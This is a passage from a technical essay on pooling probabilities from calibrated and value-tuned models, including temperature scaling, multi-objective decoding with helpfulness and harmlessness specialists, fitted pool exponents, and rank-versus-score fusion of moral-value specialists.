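| Uncalibrated, raw scores added with tuned weights | 90.3 | 72.1 |

Calibration raised accuracy on the natural shifts by about 1.1 points. Well over half of that gain came from DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. On most of the other datasets for which the paper reports results with and without calibration, the difference was less than a point.

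Tuned weights did best on familiar data and worst on shifted data, because tuning favours whichever model does better on familiar data. In CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic online comments, tuning favoured the standard model, and the combination scored 60.3% on shifted data, against 76.0% with equal weights. But in Waterbirds, a test of telling waterbirds from landbirds, the robust model did better even on familiar data, and tuning raised the score on shifted data from 66.9% to 88.1%. Tuned weights are fixed, so they favour the same model on every input, whereas confidence can favour different models on different inputs.

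### Whether relative confidence survives the shift

The argument applies only when there is a single right answer, since the calculation combines evidence about one label. It also requires labelled examples for fitting the temperatures, and the models' relative confidence must remain reliable when the data change. A developer with only familiar data can't check this last condition.

The models in these experiments did not stay calibrated when the data shifted. After fitting, the standard models' average calibration error was 1.6 points on familiar data and 11.3 on shifted data, while the robust models' was 2.3 and 6.8. Kumar and colleagues explain why the combination can still work in two idealised cases. If the shift weakens both models' cues equally, both become overconfident by the same factor and the decisions stay the same. If the standard model's cue is missing, that model spreads its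 probability evenly over the options, so the robust model determines the choice.

They offer the missing mane in Living-17 as an example of the second case, but their measurements don't fit it well. An even spread over the 17 options would put about 6% on each. The standard model's average confidence on the new subtypes was 89.2%, though it was right only 77.7% of the time. The robust model was more accurate, at 82.2%, and also more confident, at 90.8%, but its lead in confidence was only 1.6 percentage points.

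Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found that networks they trained from scratch also stayed too confident on unfamiliar subtypes, such as a new kind of bear. On Living-17, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 89.2% on familiar subtypes to 56.8% on new ones, while its confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. When familiar images were blurred or otherwise corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount, confidence fell about twice as much. A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes cut the calibration error on new ones from 27.6 points to 19.6, which is still far too high. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on new subtypes, and Su and colleagues point out that rescaling can't repair that. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar limit in satellite-image models. A temperature fitted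 on clear images barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

Neither of these studies combined a standard model with a robust one, so they don't refute the method, which can tolerate overconfidence that both models share. But they suggest it is risky to assume a model will become unsure when its cues stop working.

The model with lower average confidence can even be the more accurate one. On the African images in Landcover, the robust model was 6 points less confident than the standard one but about 5 points more accurate. The combination still did slightly better than either, though by less than the variation between training runs. This may be because the combination uses each model's confidence on individual images, and the robust model could have been more confident on enough of the images where the two disagreed.

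The method fails when a cue's correlation with the label reverses. In the Waterbirds training data, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, and the shifted test swaps the backgrounds. A standard model that relies on the background is therefore confident but wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that under such a reversal the combination cannot outperform the robust model alone. Their averages imply an accuracy of about 75% for the combination over the three reversed datasets, compared with about 83% for the robust models and 61% for the standard ones.

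### Calibrating the members or the combination

As Gneiting and Ranjan's result implies, calibrating both members doesn't make their average calibrated. The pool's confidence in its chosen option is the average of the probabilities its members assign to that option, and no member assigns any option a higher probability than its own favourite. The pool's confidence therefore can't exceed the members' average confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that if each member's average confidence matches its accuracy, and the pool is more accurate than its members are on average, the pool must be underconfident. Kumar and colleagues' combination is an example. On familiar data under the natural shifts, its members were right 88.7% and 86.8% of the time, so the combination's average confidence could be at most about 88%, although it was right 90.3% of the time.

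One remedy is to fit the temperature to the pooled output. When Wu and Gales did this for copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, the calibration error fell to 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 when they calibrated each copy separately and 11.6 with no calibration. For a larger network, the error was about 1.6 points in all three cases. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* compared separate temperatures with a single shared one fitted to the averaged output. For image classifiers, separate temperatures improved each member's calibration but worsened the ensemble's. The shared temperature was generally better, although the gains were often modest and it could harm calibration in a test on graph data.

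A shared temperature divides every model's scores by the same number, so a model that was more overconfident than another remains so. This matters little for copies of one network, which tend to be miscalibrated in similar ways. But when a standard model is combined with a robust one, the more overconfident model would still have too much influence on the result. A designer can instead calibrate each model separately, pool their probabilities, and then fit one more temperature to the pooled probabilities. This last step corrects the system's reported confidence without changing its decisions.

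That extra step may not help on shifted data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested groups of three classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Calibrating the pooled output gave lower error on familiar data in most tasks, but calibrating the members first gave lower error on shifted data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the group underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence the shift causes.

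### One temperature across several domains

A temperature can also be wrong for part of the data it was fitted to. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained small language models to give probabilities for multiple-choice questions in four domains (general, medical, legal and financial) and fitted one temperature per model to a mixture of all four. The table shows calibration error in percentage points before and after applying the temperature, for the models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

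| Domain | 0.8 billion: before | After | 4 billion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 1.07 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| General | 3.03 | 1.69 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Medical | 0.17 | 1.13 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Legal | 5.70 | 4.03 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| Financial | 1.50 | 3.06 | 1.40 | 1.77 |

The smaller model had been about 3 points overconfident on general questions and almost perfectly calibrated on medical ones. Its temperature of 1.108 lowered its confidence on all questions, which left it still overconfident on general questions but underconfident on medical and financial ones. These opposite errors partly cancel when all the questions are binned together, so the overall calibration error of 0.28 is lower than the error in any single domain. The changes are small, and for a third model, with 2 billion parameters, the fitted temperature improved calibration in every domain.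 But the effect could be larger for a model whose confidence varies more between topics.

In a logarithmic pool, a temperature of 1.108 would cut the smaller model's exponent by about 10% on every question, including the medical ones, where its confidence was already well calibrated. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each domain when the question's domain is known.

### Two specialists without a common answer

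The cropland calculation also works for the question about household cleaners, with each specialist calibrated against its own labels. When the helpfulness specialist gives "answer" a probability of 0.6, raters who consider only helpfulness prefer an answer 60% of the time. When the harmlessness specialist gives "refuse" 0.95, raters who consider only harm prefer a refusal 95% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives "refuse" a probability of about 0.93.

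Anyone could check the 79% prediction for the satellite images by counting how many of the images showed cropland. This check doesn't work for the 0.93, because the two specialists aren't trying to predict the same label. Both may be right, since an answer can be more helpful and a refusal safer.

Calibration would still change the balance between the specialists for reasons unrelated to importance. A calibrated specialist can be confident only where its own labels are predictable. If raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness, the harmlessness specialist can be more confident and will gain influence, even if the designer cares more about helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues could tell that calibration had improved their combination because they could count its errors. Counting errors here would first require someone to label the right overall reply to each prompt, which is the judgement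 the stated weights are meant to express.

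## Language models tuned for different values and combined at each word

A language model chooses several hundred words in one reply, and each choice depends on the ones before it. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a *token*, which may be only part of a word). Value specialists can therefore disagree at every word, and a small difference in confidence at the first word can determine whether the user gets an answer or a refusal.

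Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined specialists in this way. They wanted users to be able to choose their own balance between values without a new training run for each balance. Their method, multi-objective decoding, has three steps:

1. Start from one *reference model* and tune a separate copy for each objective. Training rewards the copy when a scorer for that objective rates its replies highly, and penalises it for moving away from the reference model.
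2. To write a reply, give every specialist the prompt and the text so far, and collect their probabilities for the next word.
3. Raise each specialist's probability to its stated weight, multiply the results, and add the word with the largest product to the text. Then repeat from step 2.

This is a logarithmic pool that always picks the highest-scoring option. The specialists must share a vocabulary and must all run for every word.

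### Why multiplying works

Training looks for the model p that maximises

average reward R − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p_ref) over replies drawn from p, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The best model for objective i has a simple form:

pᵢ(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(Rᵢ(y)/β) ÷ Zᵢ

where y is a reply and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes −β times the divergence of p from pᵢ, which is largest when the two are equal.

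Raising each specialist to its weight and multiplying gives

p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ ∝ p_ref × exp((w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/β)

because the weights sum to one, so the copies of p_ref combine into exactly one. The right-hand side is the model that training on the weighted reward w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ would have produced. So for specialists of this kind, the logarithmic pool does have a derivation in which the weights express importance. With equal weights, a point of harmlessness reward makes up for a point of helpfulness reward.

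The product rule follows from this particular penalty. If training instead penalises KL(p_ref ‖ p), the same reasoning leads to a weighted harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to a single low probability. If two equally weighted specialists give a word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the product rule gives about 0.095 before rescaling and the harmonic mean about 0.02.

The derivation applies to whole replies, while the algorithm picks one word at a time, without information about whether the specialists will agree on what comes next. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower quality. The derivation also assumes that every specialist has the same β.

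### Unequal penalties

If specialist i has its own penalty βᵢ, the product becomes

p_ref × exp((w₁/β₁)R₁ + … + (wₙ/βₙ)Rₙ)

so the real weights are proportional to wᵢ/βᵢ. With stated weights of 0.5 each and penalties of 0.1 and 0.05, they are 5 and 10, and the second objective has twice the say of the first. Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving its β, because only the ratio R/β enters the formula. A scorer that marks replies out of ten therefore produces a more influential specialist than one that makes the same judgements out of five. Adding a constant to a reward changes nothing, because Zᵢ absorbs it.

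Suppose the user again asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the reference model has three candidate first words. "Bleach" begins a direct answer, "Never" begins a warning about what not to mix, and "Sorry" begins a refusal. For simplicity, this example assumes that the first word determines the whole reply.

| Word | Reference model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness specialist, β = 0.1 | Harmlessness specialist, β = 0.1 | Harmlessness specialist, β = 0.05 |
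|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.372 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.730 | 0.960 |

With equal stated weights, the pooled probabilities are:

| Word | Both penalties 0.1 | Harmlessness penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 0.359 | 0.187 |
| Never | **0.461** | 0.395 |
| Sorry | 0.180 | **0.418** |

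The system goes from giving a warning to refusing, although the stated weights, the rewards and each specialist's favourite word are all the same.

A designer who knows the penalties can correct for them. Rearranging the formula for a specialist gives Rᵢ = βᵢ × log(pᵢ/p_ref) plus a constant. Putting this into the model the designer wants, with an overall penalty β* of the designer's choice, gives

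P ∝ p_ref^(1 − v₁ − … − vₙ) × p₁^v₁ × … × pₙ^vₙ, where vᵢ = wᵢβᵢ ÷ β*

Each specialist's exponent is proportional to its weight times its penalty, and the reference model's exponent brings the total to 1. In the example, with β* = 0.1, the exponents are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.25 for harmlessness and 0.25 for the reference model, which exactly restores the first column of pooled probabilities. If β* = w₁β₁ + … + wₙβₙ, the reference model's exponent is zero, so it doesn't have to run. The specialists' exponents in the example are then 2/3 and 1/3, and "Never" has the highest probability, at 0.48. The appendix by Shi and colleagues includes the single-specialist version, which comes from an earlier method called DeRa.

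Lowering β sharpens only the part of a specialist's distribution that comes from the reward, while lowering the temperature sharpens the whole distribution, including the part inherited from the reference model. If a specialist has been sharpened by temperature, multiplying its exponent by that temperature corrects for the sharpening.

The β in a training script may also differ from the one that describes the finished model, because developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum. A better estimate comes from plotting log(pᵢ/p_ref) against the reward for a sample of replies to the same prompt. For a fully trained specialist, the points lie on a line with slope 1/β. If the points are widely scattered, no single exponent will correct the specialist.

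### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

Shi and colleagues tuned three copies of a Llama-2-7B reference model by reinforcement learning, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They used ready-made scorers for training and used the same scorers to grade the replies to 2,000 test prompts.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
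| 0, 1, 0 | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| 0.33 each | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.40 | 1.16 | 0.67 |

Giving an objective most of the weight raises its score, so the weights do work as a control. It is harder to tell whether a weight of 0.4 gives a specialist 40% of the influence. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a weighted average of the three specialists' own scores would be 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.28 for harmlessness, but the combination scored 0.23 and 0.48. A more confident harmlessness specialist could explain the shift toward harmlessness, but so could a tendency for a few cautious words to make a reply much less helpful. Each scorer has its own scale, and the paper doesn't list a β for each specialist, so readers can't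 calculate the effective weights.

The paper also compared multi-objective decoding with averaging the specialists' parameters into a single network. With equal weights, decoding had the higher weighted score, 0.44 against 0.39, although averaging scored higher at three of the ten weightings tested. At all ten, decoding scored lower than averaging on helpfulness and higher on harmlessness and humour, so the same weights produced a different balance of the three depending on the method.

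Changing one specialist's temperature while holding the stated weights fixed would test hidden influence directly. Shi and colleagues didn't do this, and no published experiment of the kind has turned up. In a logarithmic pool, halving a specialist's temperature has the same effect as doubling its exponent, and the top word depends only on the ratios between exponents. Halving the harmlessness specialist's temperature at stated weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would therefore make the effective exponents equal, and the system would choose the same words as it does at 0.33 each. Based on the scores in their table, harmlessness would rise from 0.10 to 0.50 and helpfulness would fall from 0.49 to 0.15.

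### How post-training changes confidence

Differences of that size between specialists are realistic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities for the first word of answers to 22,267 factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*, at successive stages of training in two families of open models. The table gives the entropy, which is lower when the probabilities are more concentrated, and the average gap between the scores of the top two words, which equals the log-odds between them.

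| Stage | Zephyr: entropy | Zephyr: gap | Tülu 3: entropy | Tülu 3: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.15 | 1.59 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Imitation of example answers | 1.98 | 1.47 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| Preference tuning | 0.70 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | – | – | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Entropy fell at every stage. Preference tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. It multiplied the gap by 2.6 in the Zephyr models but by only 1.2 in the Tülu 3 models. A logarithmic pool adds log-odds, so if two specialists with the same stated weight disagreed about their top two words, one with Zephyr's final gap would have 2.6 times the influence of one with the gap from the stage before. These figures are averages over factual questions, and the gaps for value specialists may differ.

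Some of the added confidence was misplaced. In the Tülu 3 models, the number of wrong answers with an average word probability of at least 0.95 rose from 63 in the base model to 852 in the final model. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to DPO's objective, which sets no upper limit on the gap between better and worse replies. A DPO specialist that trains longer on consistent preferences can therefore become more confident without a change in the β its developer set.

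Other work finds the same direction of change:

- *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates that alignment tuning typically reduces the effective number of next-word options by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply the reduction can be from 12 options to 1.2, and in a value dispute the opening often determines whether the model refuses.
- *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy falls more when training uses high-reward samples than when it uses low-reward ones. A specialist could thus become sharper because its scorer hands out high marks more often.
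- In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its own responses, right and wrong alike. This happened even when training used only the signals that should have made the sampled responses less likely.
- *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that instruction tuning lowers entropy but makes models worse at predicting real text, and that both effects are stronger in larger models. Specialists of different sizes may therefore differ in confidence even when developers tune them in the same way.

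The reward models used in reinforcement learning can also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research, which found that these models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not the responses are correct.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. In multi-objective decoding, each specialist is normally given the joint reply as its own output, including the words that other specialists chose. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes some specialists more confident than others.

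### A coding score below every component

Shi and colleagues' most puzzling result comes from three models in the Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code, and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety (HH) and the other for general quality (Ultra). The table gives scores for coding, reasoning and mathematics, where higher is better, and for toxic output, where lower is better.

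| Model or weights (code, HH, Ultra) | Coding | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 41.68 | 49.1 | 33 | 5 |
| HH alone | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Ultra alone | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 |

With nearly equal weights, the combination beat every member at reasoning and almost eliminated toxic output, but its coding score of 21.95 was lower than any member's. Three combinations of only the code model and HH scored between 28.66 and 43.29 on coding, so the problem appeared only when Ultra was added.

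The paper does not test whether confidence caused this. There is some reason to suspect it, because the code model learned only by imitating example answers, while HH and Ultra also went through DPO, the stage that sharpened the models in Huang and colleagues' study. If DPO sharpened them too, they could have outweighed the code model at points where its prediction was better. That would explain a fall towards their own scores of 26.2 and 27.4, but not below them. The extra loss may come from combining models word by word. Even if each model would write a correct program alone, a reply that mixes lines from both programs can fail to run.

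These models also don't meet the derivation's assumptions. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models don't share a reference model, and the code model had no explicit reward. Shi and colleagues treat imitation as if it optimised a hidden reward, but the scale of that reward is still unknown. A designer therefore can't tell what trade-off a weight of 0.33 makes between the models' rewards without testing it, as the paper did.

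### How much error the theory allows

Real specialists are never exactly optimal, so Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss:

loss ≤ 2 × exp(C) × L

The loss is how far the weighted reward minus the penalty falls below its best possible value, measured in units of β. L is the largest difference, over all replies and specialists, between the actual specialist's log-probability for a reply and the ideal specialist's. C is an upper limit on KL(p_ref ‖ pᵢ), the divergence of the reference model from each specialist, for both the actual and ideal versions.

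Sharp specialists raise both C and L. C becomes large when a specialist gives almost no probability to replies that the reference model often produces. L becomes large when the specialist is sharper than it should be, because the difference between two log probabilities grows without limit as one of the probabilities approaches zero.

In the three-word example, suppose the designer assumes a β of 0.1 for harmlessness but the specialist behaves as if it were 0.05. Then C is 2.43, L is 2.73, and the formula's upper bound on the loss is 62. The actual loss is 0.17, and even the worst possible choice of words would lose only 1.7. The bound is even looser for a full reply because divergence adds up over the words. If it averages 0.1 per word over 100 words, C is 10 and the formula multiplies L by about 44,000.

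Shi and colleagues argue that C stays small in practice because developers penalise divergence and stop training early. In one test, they deliberately stopped training early for specialists in helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The equal-weight combination averaged 59.5 over five measures of quality, against 57.0 to 59.0 for the specialists alone, so imperfect specialists can still combine well. But neither the average score nor the formula shows whether each objective had the influence its weight was meant to give it.

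### Weights that change during the reply

Some newer methods don't use fixed, stated weights. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) try to improve whichever objective is doing worst. They train a predictor for each objective that estimates the final reward from an unfinished reply. At each step, the reference model proposes several continuations, and an algorithm searches for the weights under which the best possible policy would earn the least reward. It then adds the continuation with the highest predicted reward under those weights.

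This tends to equalise the expected rewards of the objectives. Low values of a setting λ spread the weight across the objectives, while high values put most of it on one. Son and colleagues report that their method achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with, on tasks with up to ten objectives.

The method removes the stated weights but still depends on the reward scales. It compares scores to find the worst-off objective, which makes sense only if a score of 0.5 is equally good on every scale. Adding a constant to one reward has no effect in multi-objective decoding, but here it can change which objective gets the weight. If a developer subtracts two from every harmlessness score, harmlessness will appear worse off and have more influence on the reply.

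Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, instead use confidence explicitly to set the weights. Their method, BlendIn, pairs an untuned base model with a tuned guide. When the base model's top word has a probability below 0.4, BlendIn combines the two models in a linear pool. The guide's weight is its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's word is also plausible under the base model. If the base model's top probability is 0.3 and the guide's is 0.9, the guide gets a weight of 0.75 before any bonus.

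Gan and colleagues found that existing methods, which simply accept the guide's word, tended to do worse when they used the guide for more than about a fifth of the text. Blending improved results by up to 50% on the difficult pairs. This makes sense if the guide's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. But confidence counts twice, as it did in Cao and Fleet's rule, and since tuning itself sharpens models, a tuned guide may get extra weight just for being tuned. If the guide and the base model were specialists for two values, the rule would make explicit a bias toward the more confident model that is otherwise hidden.

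Using stated weights directly can also be a mistake in other kinds of combination. *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that merging the parameters of separately tuned specialists in proportion to a user's preferences is not optimal. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) combines specialized image generators at each denoising step, weighting each by its stated weight times its precision, the same formula as for the image and text encoders. The stated weights alone are exact there only if all the specialists have the same variance.

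### Exponents fitted to a trusted reward

If nobody knows the specialists' scales, a developer can choose whatever exponents give the best results. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) do this in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* with a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", whose exponents don't have to sum to one and can be negative or much larger than one.

Fitting the exponents requires a *trusted reward*, a measure of success that the developer accepts as correct. One model writes candidate replies to a set of calibration questions. Every model in the pool scores each candidate, and the trusted reward marks it right or wrong. An optimiser then adjusts the exponents to maximise the average trusted reward of the replies the pool would select. After that, the exponents stay fixed and the system no longer needs the trusted reward.

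A simplified case shows why this corrects for hidden confidence. Wang and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which the models' log-odds for the right answer follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. The best exponents are then proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the models' average log-odds and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the models' errors are independent, each exponent is proportional to the model's average log-odds divided by their variance. Doubling a model's log-odds doubles their average and quadruples their variance, so its exponent halves and its influence stays the same. This also holds when errors are correlated, in which case the formula gives smaller exponents to models that largely repeat each other.

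Wang and colleagues first tested the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images and text, with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. They fitted two exponents on 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it chose the most probable one. Together, the two generally did at least as well as the better one alone. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its exponent became negative, because a scorer that is usually wrong helps rule answers out.

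The second test combined four small language models' judgements on school mathematics problems, using 200 problems for fitting and 1,119 for testing. Each model in turn wrote the candidates.

| Model that wrote the candidates (accuracy alone) | Gemma-3-1B's exponent | Qwen2-1.5B's exponent | Qwen3-0.6B's exponent | Phi-3.5-mini's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (43.7%) | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
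| Qwen2-1.5B (44.1%) | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (63.6%) | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (81.5%) | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

The fitted pool tended to do better than choosing the candidate with the highest score from one model or the highest plain sum of scores from all four, except when Phi, the strongest model, wrote the candidates. In that case, every method gave only a slight improvement.

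The exponents look large because they multiply a reply's *average* log-probability per token. For a reply of 150 tokens, an exponent of 33.9 on the average is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.23 on the probability of the whole reply. Phi always has the largest exponent, as one would hope, but its size varies by a factor of four, and Qwen2's exponent changes sign. A fitted exponent is therefore the number that makes this particular group work best on these candidates, not a measure of a model's importance or quality. A developer who changes one member should fit all the exponents again.

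The trusted reward for mathematics is an answer key, and the most natural substitute when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict is a panel of people who choose the best overall reply from several candidates for each of 200 difficult prompts. Exponents fitted to the panel's choices would cancel any differences in sharpness between the specialists, and the panel would never have to agree on a number such as 0.7.

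The value judgement would then lie in the panel's verdicts. The exponents would only be a means of reproducing those verdicts, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about priorities from the published exponents. The designer would instead have to justify the choice of panel and prompts, both of which would matter a great deal. If the prompts included few dangerous requests, for example, keeping a large exponent on harmlessness would do little to help match the panel's verdicts.

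Testing on further, held-out verdicts would at least show whether any fixed exponents can reproduce the panel's judgement. Fixed exponents may fail because people might accept a small risk for a useful answer about cleaning products but refuse any risk for one about explosives.

Negative exponents would need a separate rule. Reversing an unreliable scorer's ratings makes sense in a mathematics problem. But if a company used customer satisfaction as its trusted reward and customers disliked refusals, the harmlessness specialist could end up with a negative exponent, and the system would favour the replies that this specialist rated least acceptable. A designer who wants harmlessness to count in its own right would have to forbid that result in advance, even if doing so lowered the trusted reward.

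## Five moral specialists combined by score and by rank

A designer who doesn't know how much weight each specialist's scores deserve can ignore their size and use only each specialist's ranking of the options. In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) average scores in some combinations and ranks in others. Their specialists represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These five values come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of how moral concerns differ between people.

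The system answers a question in four steps:

1. Five copies of a 12-billion-parameter chat model, each tuned with DPO on examples of one value, write an answer.
2. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, splits the answers into short moral claims. The system pools the claims and forms every possible pair.
3. A classifier gives each pair five scores, one per value, and a fusion procedure turns the five lists of scores into a single ranking.
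4. GPT-4.1-nano rewrites the top pair as a reply.

One test question asked how bad things would be if the world had never started recycling in the 1990s. The five answers contained 14 claims, which form 91 possible pairs. The winning pair combined the care agent's claim that pollution would be much higher with the fairness agent's claim that recycling conserves the shared environment.

### Where the scores come from

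All five lists come from one logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates probabilities from a numerical summary of the text. The tuned agents don't score anything, so their confidence in their own answers never enters the fusion. Instead, the spread of the classifier's probabilities for a value across pairs acts as confidence.

The classifier learned from the dataset described in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers read a question and a chatbot's reply, wrote a moral rule that applied to the reply, marked which values the rule involved, and wrote a revised answer. Because the classifier learned from these value labels, a high care score probably means that a claim is about care, whether or not the claim is caring.

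Some values are also harder to detect than others. When Ziems and colleagues trained classifiers to label the rules, the best one scored 75.3 out of 100 for care but only 40.8 for sanctity, a rare label. A classifier that can barely detect sanctity tends to give all the pairs similar probabilities for it, so sanctity has little effect when scores are averaged, however much the designer cares about it.

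The agents do influence the result by supplying claims. In the recycling example, the care agent supplied four of the 14 claims, so 46 of the 91 pairs included at least one of its claims. The authority agent supplied two, and 25 pairs included at least one of them.

### Averaging scores or ranks

Suppose a student asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and three of the scorers compare three replies. The table gives each score, with its rank in brackets.

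| Reply | Loyalty | Fairness | Authority | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the friend | 0.05 (3) | 0.60 (1) | 0.58 (1) | 0.41 | **1.67** |
| Talk to the friend first | 0.50 (2) | 0.55 (2) | 0.54 (2) | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| Say nothing | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.50 (3) | **0.65** | 2.33 |

The loyalty scores span a range of 0.90, while those from the other two scorers span 0.10 and 0.08. The average score therefore puts the replies in the same order as the loyalty scores, although the other two scorers both rank them in the opposite order. The average rank selects the reply those two ranked first. If the loyalty scores ran only from 0.51 to 0.55, the average score would select it too.

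Rescaling each list so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 also fixes this example, giving averages of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33. Not all researchers who use this family of methods rescale their scores. *A Model Fusion Approach for Enhancing Credit Approval Decision Making* (2026) puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them, while *Diversity-Aware Ensemble of Quantum-Classical Models via Combinatorial Fusion* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines raw scores. Wu and colleagues' formulas contain no rescaling step, and their worked example adds up raw marks.

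### Diversity strength

Two of the four fusion rules are the plain average score and the plain average rank. The other two weight each specialist by its *diversity strength*, which measures how unusual the shape of its scores is.

To calculate it, one sorts a specialist's rescaled scores from highest to lowest, which gives a curve f(1), f(2), …, f(n). The distance between specialists A and B, which Wu and colleagues call cognitive diversity, is

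CD(A, B) = √{[(f_A(1) − f_B(1))² + … + (f_A(n) − f_B(n))²] ÷ n}

A specialist's diversity strength, DS, is its average distance from the others. The weighted score rule weights each specialist in proportion to DS, and the weighted rank rule weights each in proportion to 1/DS.

Sorting removes all information about which candidate got which score. In the exam example, every scorer's rescaled curve is 1, 0.5, 0, so the distance between loyalty and fairness is zero even though they rank the replies in opposite orders. Despite its name, cognitive diversity therefore doesn't measure disagreement about what to do.

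What it does pick up is an unusually steep curve. Suppose four specialists' scores for five candidates fall evenly, from 1 through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0, while the fifth specialist has one clear favourite and gives 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. The fifth curve lies at a distance D of about 0.37 from each of the others, which lie at distance zero from one another. The fifth specialist's diversity strength is then D, and each of the others has D/4. The weights are

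score rule: D ÷ (D + 4 × D/4) = 1/2

rank rule: (1/D) ÷ (1/D + 4 × 4/D) = 1/17

The steep specialist gets 50% of the weight under the score rule and about 6% under the rank rule, compared with 20% under equal weights. When it has 50%, its favourite beats its second choice unless almost all the other specialists put the favourite last and the second choice first. With equal weights, the second choice would win if each of the other specialists preferred it by a single step.

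These curves already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't prevent the effect. D also cancels out of both formulas, so even a tiny difference in shape would produce the same weights. The rank rule doesn't need a reciprocal to account for lower ranks being better, though that may be why it has one. A larger weight gives a specialist more influence whichever end of the scale is best, so the reciprocal only reverses which specialists gain influence.

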